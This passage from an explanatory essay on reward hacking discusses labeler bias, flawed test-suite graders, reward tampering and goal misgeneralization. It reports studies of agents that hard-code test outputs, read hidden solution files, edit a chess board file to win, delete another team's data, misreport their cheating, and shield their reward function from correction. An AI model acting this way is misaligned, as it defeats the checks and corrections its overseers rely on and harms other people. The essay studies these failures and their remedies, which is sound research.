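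The pairs came from the current policy's own responses, which may matter. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that pairs chosen by disagreement often show behavior that the current policy no longer produces, and that asking about its recent behavior instead improved performance significantly. De Haan and colleagues also asked about states that the candidate policies had reached.

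Two other studies found no benefit from choosing pairs carefully. In one, *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random pairs with pairs chosen for uncertainty in an online version of direct preference optimization. The chosen pairs brought no consistent improvement, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. However, their method picks prompts on which the policy is uncertain, then chooses pairs with a large predicted gap in reward. It does not select for disagreement between reward models, so the result is only indirect evidence about Asghari and colleagues' method.

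*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) did use disagreement to choose pairs for labeling, on simulated control tasks. When crowd workers supplied the labels, none of the methods it tested did better with chosen pairs than with random ones. Disagreement may be less useful when it partly reflects differences between the judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore suggests choosing which people to ask as well as which comparisons to show them.

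Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the candidate reward models share. In the two-cue example, linear reward models trained on a few comparisons would disagree about long answers with low apparent quality, because such answers are rare. With enough ordinary data, they would all converge on (C + L)/3 and wrongly add 2 points when an answer is padded by 6.

A developer can test for such an error directly with a pair of answers that differ in one feature. They can pad an answer and ask an expert to compare it with the original, just as someone could switch the brake light on by hand and watch the driver. The reward model (C + L)/3 gives the padded version 2 more points, so under the Bradley-Terry model it should win 88% of the time. If experts don't care about the padding, it will win about half the time. Twenty comparisons are enough to show a clear difference, with about 10 wins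 instead of 18.

As with the edit tests described earlier, someone has to suspect the feature first. The reward model must also be able to use the result. If its only inputs are C and L, it can't distinguish an answer made long by padding from one made long by more substance, so no single weight on L would fit both the ordinary comparisons and the edited ones. A reward model that takes the whole text as input could in principle learn the difference.

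Disagreement between candidate reward models and edited pairs could complement each other. The models may disagree about a feature nobody has thought of, and an edited pair can expose an error they share. The policy's drift can suggest what to edit. If its answers have become longer or more confident since the last round, a developer could reverse that change in a sample of answers and ask experts to compare the two versions. None of these studies compares the ways of choosing labels on the same labeling budget, so developers still have to guess how to divide a few hundred expert judgments among them.

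## Which kinds of reward hacking does the precedent not cover?

Choosing comparisons carefully helps only if the people who answer them judge by what the designers want. If experts like padding, they will choose the padded answer in an edited pair, and the test will not reveal the flaw in a reward model that scores length. Behavioral cloning avoids this problem by treating the expert's action as correct. The causal-confusion account also assumes that a reward model learned from recorded data and that the fault lies in this model, but each assumption is false for some policies that go wrong.

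### When the feature causes the label

Tien and colleagues count the judges' own biases among the causes of a recorded choice, next to the true reward. As an invented example, suppose labelers compare answers by Q + 0.2·L, where Q is quality (the true reward) and L is length. Padding an answer by 6 units then has two different effects:

on the labelers' score: E[Q + 0.2·L | do(L = 6)] − E[Q + 0.2·L | do(L = 0)] = 1.2

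on the true reward: E[Q | do(L = 6)] − E[Q | do(L = 0)] = 0

Length is a spurious feature if the target is the true reward, but it does affect the label. A developer could measure this effect by padding randomly chosen answers and asking the same labelers to compare them with the originals. Randomizing the padding removes any confounding between length and quality. If padding is worth 1.2 points to the labelers, the padded versions would win 77% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model that learned this effect perfectly would still give a policy 1.2 points for padding, and more comparisons by the same labelers would not change that.

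If all labelers prefer longer responses, comparing groups of them can't reveal that preference. A method that looks for invariant causes of the label would correctly keep length, because length affects the label in every group.

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' 2025 study of edited answer pairs, people usually liked the added lists, which suggests that a reward model that favors lists has partly learned its labelers' taste correctly. The study used human choices as its standard, so it can't show whether the lists made the answers better or just more appealing. The chatbots that acted as judges favored flattery much more than people did. If a developer used those chatbots as labelers, flattery would be a real cause of the label, and a causally correct model of their judgments would reward it.

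To correct a bias like this, developers need information about the true reward that does not come from the same judgments. They can run the code, check the facts, or give a smaller group of experts much more time. They also have to decide what counts as a bias. If users find lists easier to read, a chatbot that writes lists may be doing what its designers want.

A policy can also change how labels depend on their causes. Suppose labelers notice 80% of the errors in the original model's answers. After policy optimization, the errors are in places that labelers seldom check, so they notice only 20%. The labelers dislike errors as much as before, but the relation between errors and labels is now weaker. This violates invariance theory's assumption that a valid intervention leaves the average label for given causes unchanged. Training on new labels could even make the reward model worse, because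 it would learn to give errors little weight. Redefining the cause as "errors that the labeler notices" could restore the invariance, but the designers want fewer errors, including the unnoticed ones.

Over a longer period, a system might change the labelers themselves. Kaddour and colleagues list this as feedback tampering, which means influencing the users who train a learned reward model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions a possible present-day case, the hypothesis that social media algorithms alter users' emotional states to obtain more likes, but does not treat it as established.

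### When nobody trained the grader

Developers often reward coding agents with a program, such as a test suite, so there is no learned reward model that could mistake a correlate for a cause. An agent that passes the tests by hard-coding the expected outputs has correctly learned what produces reward. The failure still involves a correlation, because programs that people write in good faith usually work if they pass the tests, but it was the programmer who relied on this correlation when writing the tests. Methods that search a reward model's training data for unstable correlations don't apply here, because there is no such data.

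In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of its runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table shows seven of the 20 models.

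| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the table mean little. The test covers more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

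In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder containing the reference solution and the grader's tests to each of 89 coding tasks, and software recorded whether the agent opened these files. Five models attempted the tasks under five versions of the instructions, for 2,225 runs in total. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions lowered this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solutions or tests lowered it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of runs without a warning and 59.8% with the general one. Even when the instructions named the folder and forbade reading it, Gemini opened the files in 16.3% of runs.

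Opening a file isn't always cheating. The folder's README listed the contents without forbidding anyone to read them, and in one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The rates after a warning are therefore better evidence of cheating, though they could be too low because the software recorded only the planted exploits.

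Cheating rates depend heavily on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, and on EvilGenie. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, exploit attempts occurred in only 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) across 14 models. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Counting all types of exploit, eight attempts earned some reward, and setting their scores to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

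In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. That instruction nearly makes passing the tests the whole task, so agents may cheat less often under other instructions.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examines AISI's own hacking tests, in which an agent has to find a hidden string without breaking set rules. It reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably acknowledge cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI notes that some models may have misunderstood the rules. Whether or not they did, a labeler who relies on an agent's account of its work could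 unknowingly reward cheating.

The direct remedy is to repair the grader. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved graders to where agents could not modify them and repeatedly fixed the flaws that an attacking model found. These changes made attacks much less successful but did not stop them all.

### Altering the reward signal

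An agent that exploits a gap in the tests leaves the tests as they are. Everitt and colleagues study agents that interfere with the reward process itself, which they call reward tampering. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with special nodes for an agent's decisions and for the rewards it maximizes. Let S_t be the state of the world at step t and A_t the agent's action. Θ_t stands for the parameters of the reward function actually in use, and Θ* for those of the intended one. Then

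observed reward: R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

intended reward: R*_t = R(S_t; Θ*)

The designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the world, along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. If its actions can also affect the reward function's parameters, the diagram contains a second path, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, and the agent may have an incentive to change its own reward function. Because an arrow only means that an influence is possible, this path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, though the absence of such a path would rule it out.

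In one example of reward tampering, an agent in a grid world should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks, and a visit to the user corrects it. The agent can also switch the reward for either object between 1 and −1 by standing on certain squares. The best strategy for an ordinary agent is to set both rewards to 1 and push both kinds of object into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, its observed reward is 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1. This agent isn't causally confused, because the settings it changes do cause its reward, so a better causal model of the grid world would only make it better at tampering.

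An agent can also tamper with the reward function's input. The path is then A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, where O is what the reward function observes and Θᴼ determines how that observation depends on the world. In a second version of the grid world, the agent can do the equivalent of taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the research group Palisade told OpenAI's o3 to win against a chess engine that o3 could not beat. The model edited the file that stored the board. It hacked the environment in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game.

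One of the remedies that Everitt and colleagues analyze is to have the agent judge all future states by its current reward function. At step k, it maximizes

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over future steps t

so rewriting the function later earns nothing by the current standard. But an agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its later behavior may try to protect the current one, even from correction. In the grid world it avoids the user and collects rocks. If the agent instead plans as though it would follow the current function forever, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the parameters, and it collects diamonds as intended. This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world.

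Everitt and colleagues consider addressing input tampering by basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world, since fake diamonds on the lens would not change those beliefs. The reward function must then interpret the beliefs correctly. They acknowledge that their remedies leave open how to specify a good reward. Protecting a badly written test suite from changes would not stop an agent from hard-coding the expected outputs, because hard-coding does not alter the suite.

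### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, the agent has to reach a coin. According to Chen and colleagues, the coin is always on the right during training, and agents can learn to run right instead of going to the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Tien and colleagues distinguish it from reward misidentification because the true reward is available throughout training. A perfect reward model would not prevent it, since the policy learns the wrong goal even from a correct reward.

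The CoinRun case is closer to causal confusion than to reward hacking. In the training levels, position correlates perfectly with the coin, and the policy fails when the coin is elsewhere, much as the cloned driver fails when the brake light stops indicating what an expert would do. Reward hacking also involves a gain in measured reward, which an agent that runs past the coin does not get. Unlike the cloned driver, the CoinRun agent already acts for itself during training, so the harmful shift comes from the new levels and not from its own actions.

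The same correlation could also mislead a reward model. Suppose a reward model trained on comparisons from the original levels learned to score how far right the agent gets. A policy trained on that score would run right, and after the coin moved, the policy's measured reward would stay high while its true reward fell. That would be reward misidentification, as with the Feeding robot. A developer who suspects a wrong goal can therefore check whether measured reward drops along with true reward in the changed levels.

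Remedies that vary the training conditions fit goal misgeneralization well. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in 5% of training levels, and an agent that only runs right misses it in all of those. That agent succeeds in 95% of levels, while one that seeks the coin can succeed in all of them. The reward is correct in the new levels too, so nobody has to relabel anything. But the developer has to think of moving the coin, or collect levels varied enough that its position varies by chance.

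The same habit can be reward hacking in training and goal misgeneralization later. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested coding models in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models had learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. If so, looking for the answer earned unintended reward during training, and the models kept doing it where it earned none. Gui tested the models only after training, so where they learned the habit remains an inference.

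Vaid's experiments directly varied what agents had seen. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The first group had only seen a cheat and had not been trained with rewards for cheating, so the result supports the idea that cheating carries over to new tasks but not Gui's explanation of where it starts.

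### Labelers and graders as variables

A defender of the precedent can reply that all four cases are causal and that the original account simply left out some variables. A larger graph could include the labeler and the grader:

true reward := f(response)

measured reward := g(what the grader sees of the response, grader)

A grader can be a person, a reward model trained on people's choices, or a program. If a labeler is biased by length, or a test suite accepts hard-coded outputs, then length or hard-coding affects the measured reward without affecting the true reward. Tampering adds a causal path from the agent's actions to the grader or to what the grader sees. In CoinRun, the measured reward matches the true reward, but the training levels determine both the coin's position and the route that leads to it.

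This works as a description, and it shows a developer which arrow to act on. Running a grader where the agent can't modify it removes the arrow from the agent to the grader, and placing coins at random breaks the link between coin and position. The graph also shows that padding answers and asking labelers to compare them measures how padding affects the first step toward measured reward. A developer would need to measure its effect on true reward separately.

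The graph does not provide that measurement, and it contains only the paths that somebody has thought of. If nobody knows about a flaw in a test suite, the graph will omit the path that exploits it. Some arrows also have to stay, such as the arrow from a response to its labeler, who must read the response to judge it. The response can influence the labeler through good evidence or through flattery, and deleting the arrow would remove both.

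Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy for feedback tampering that illustrates this limit. The agent optimizes the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. If the agent can predict the user's hypothetical choices accurately, it gains nothing by influencing the user. But a user who already preferred padded answers would also prefer them in the hypothetical case, so the agent would still pad its answers.
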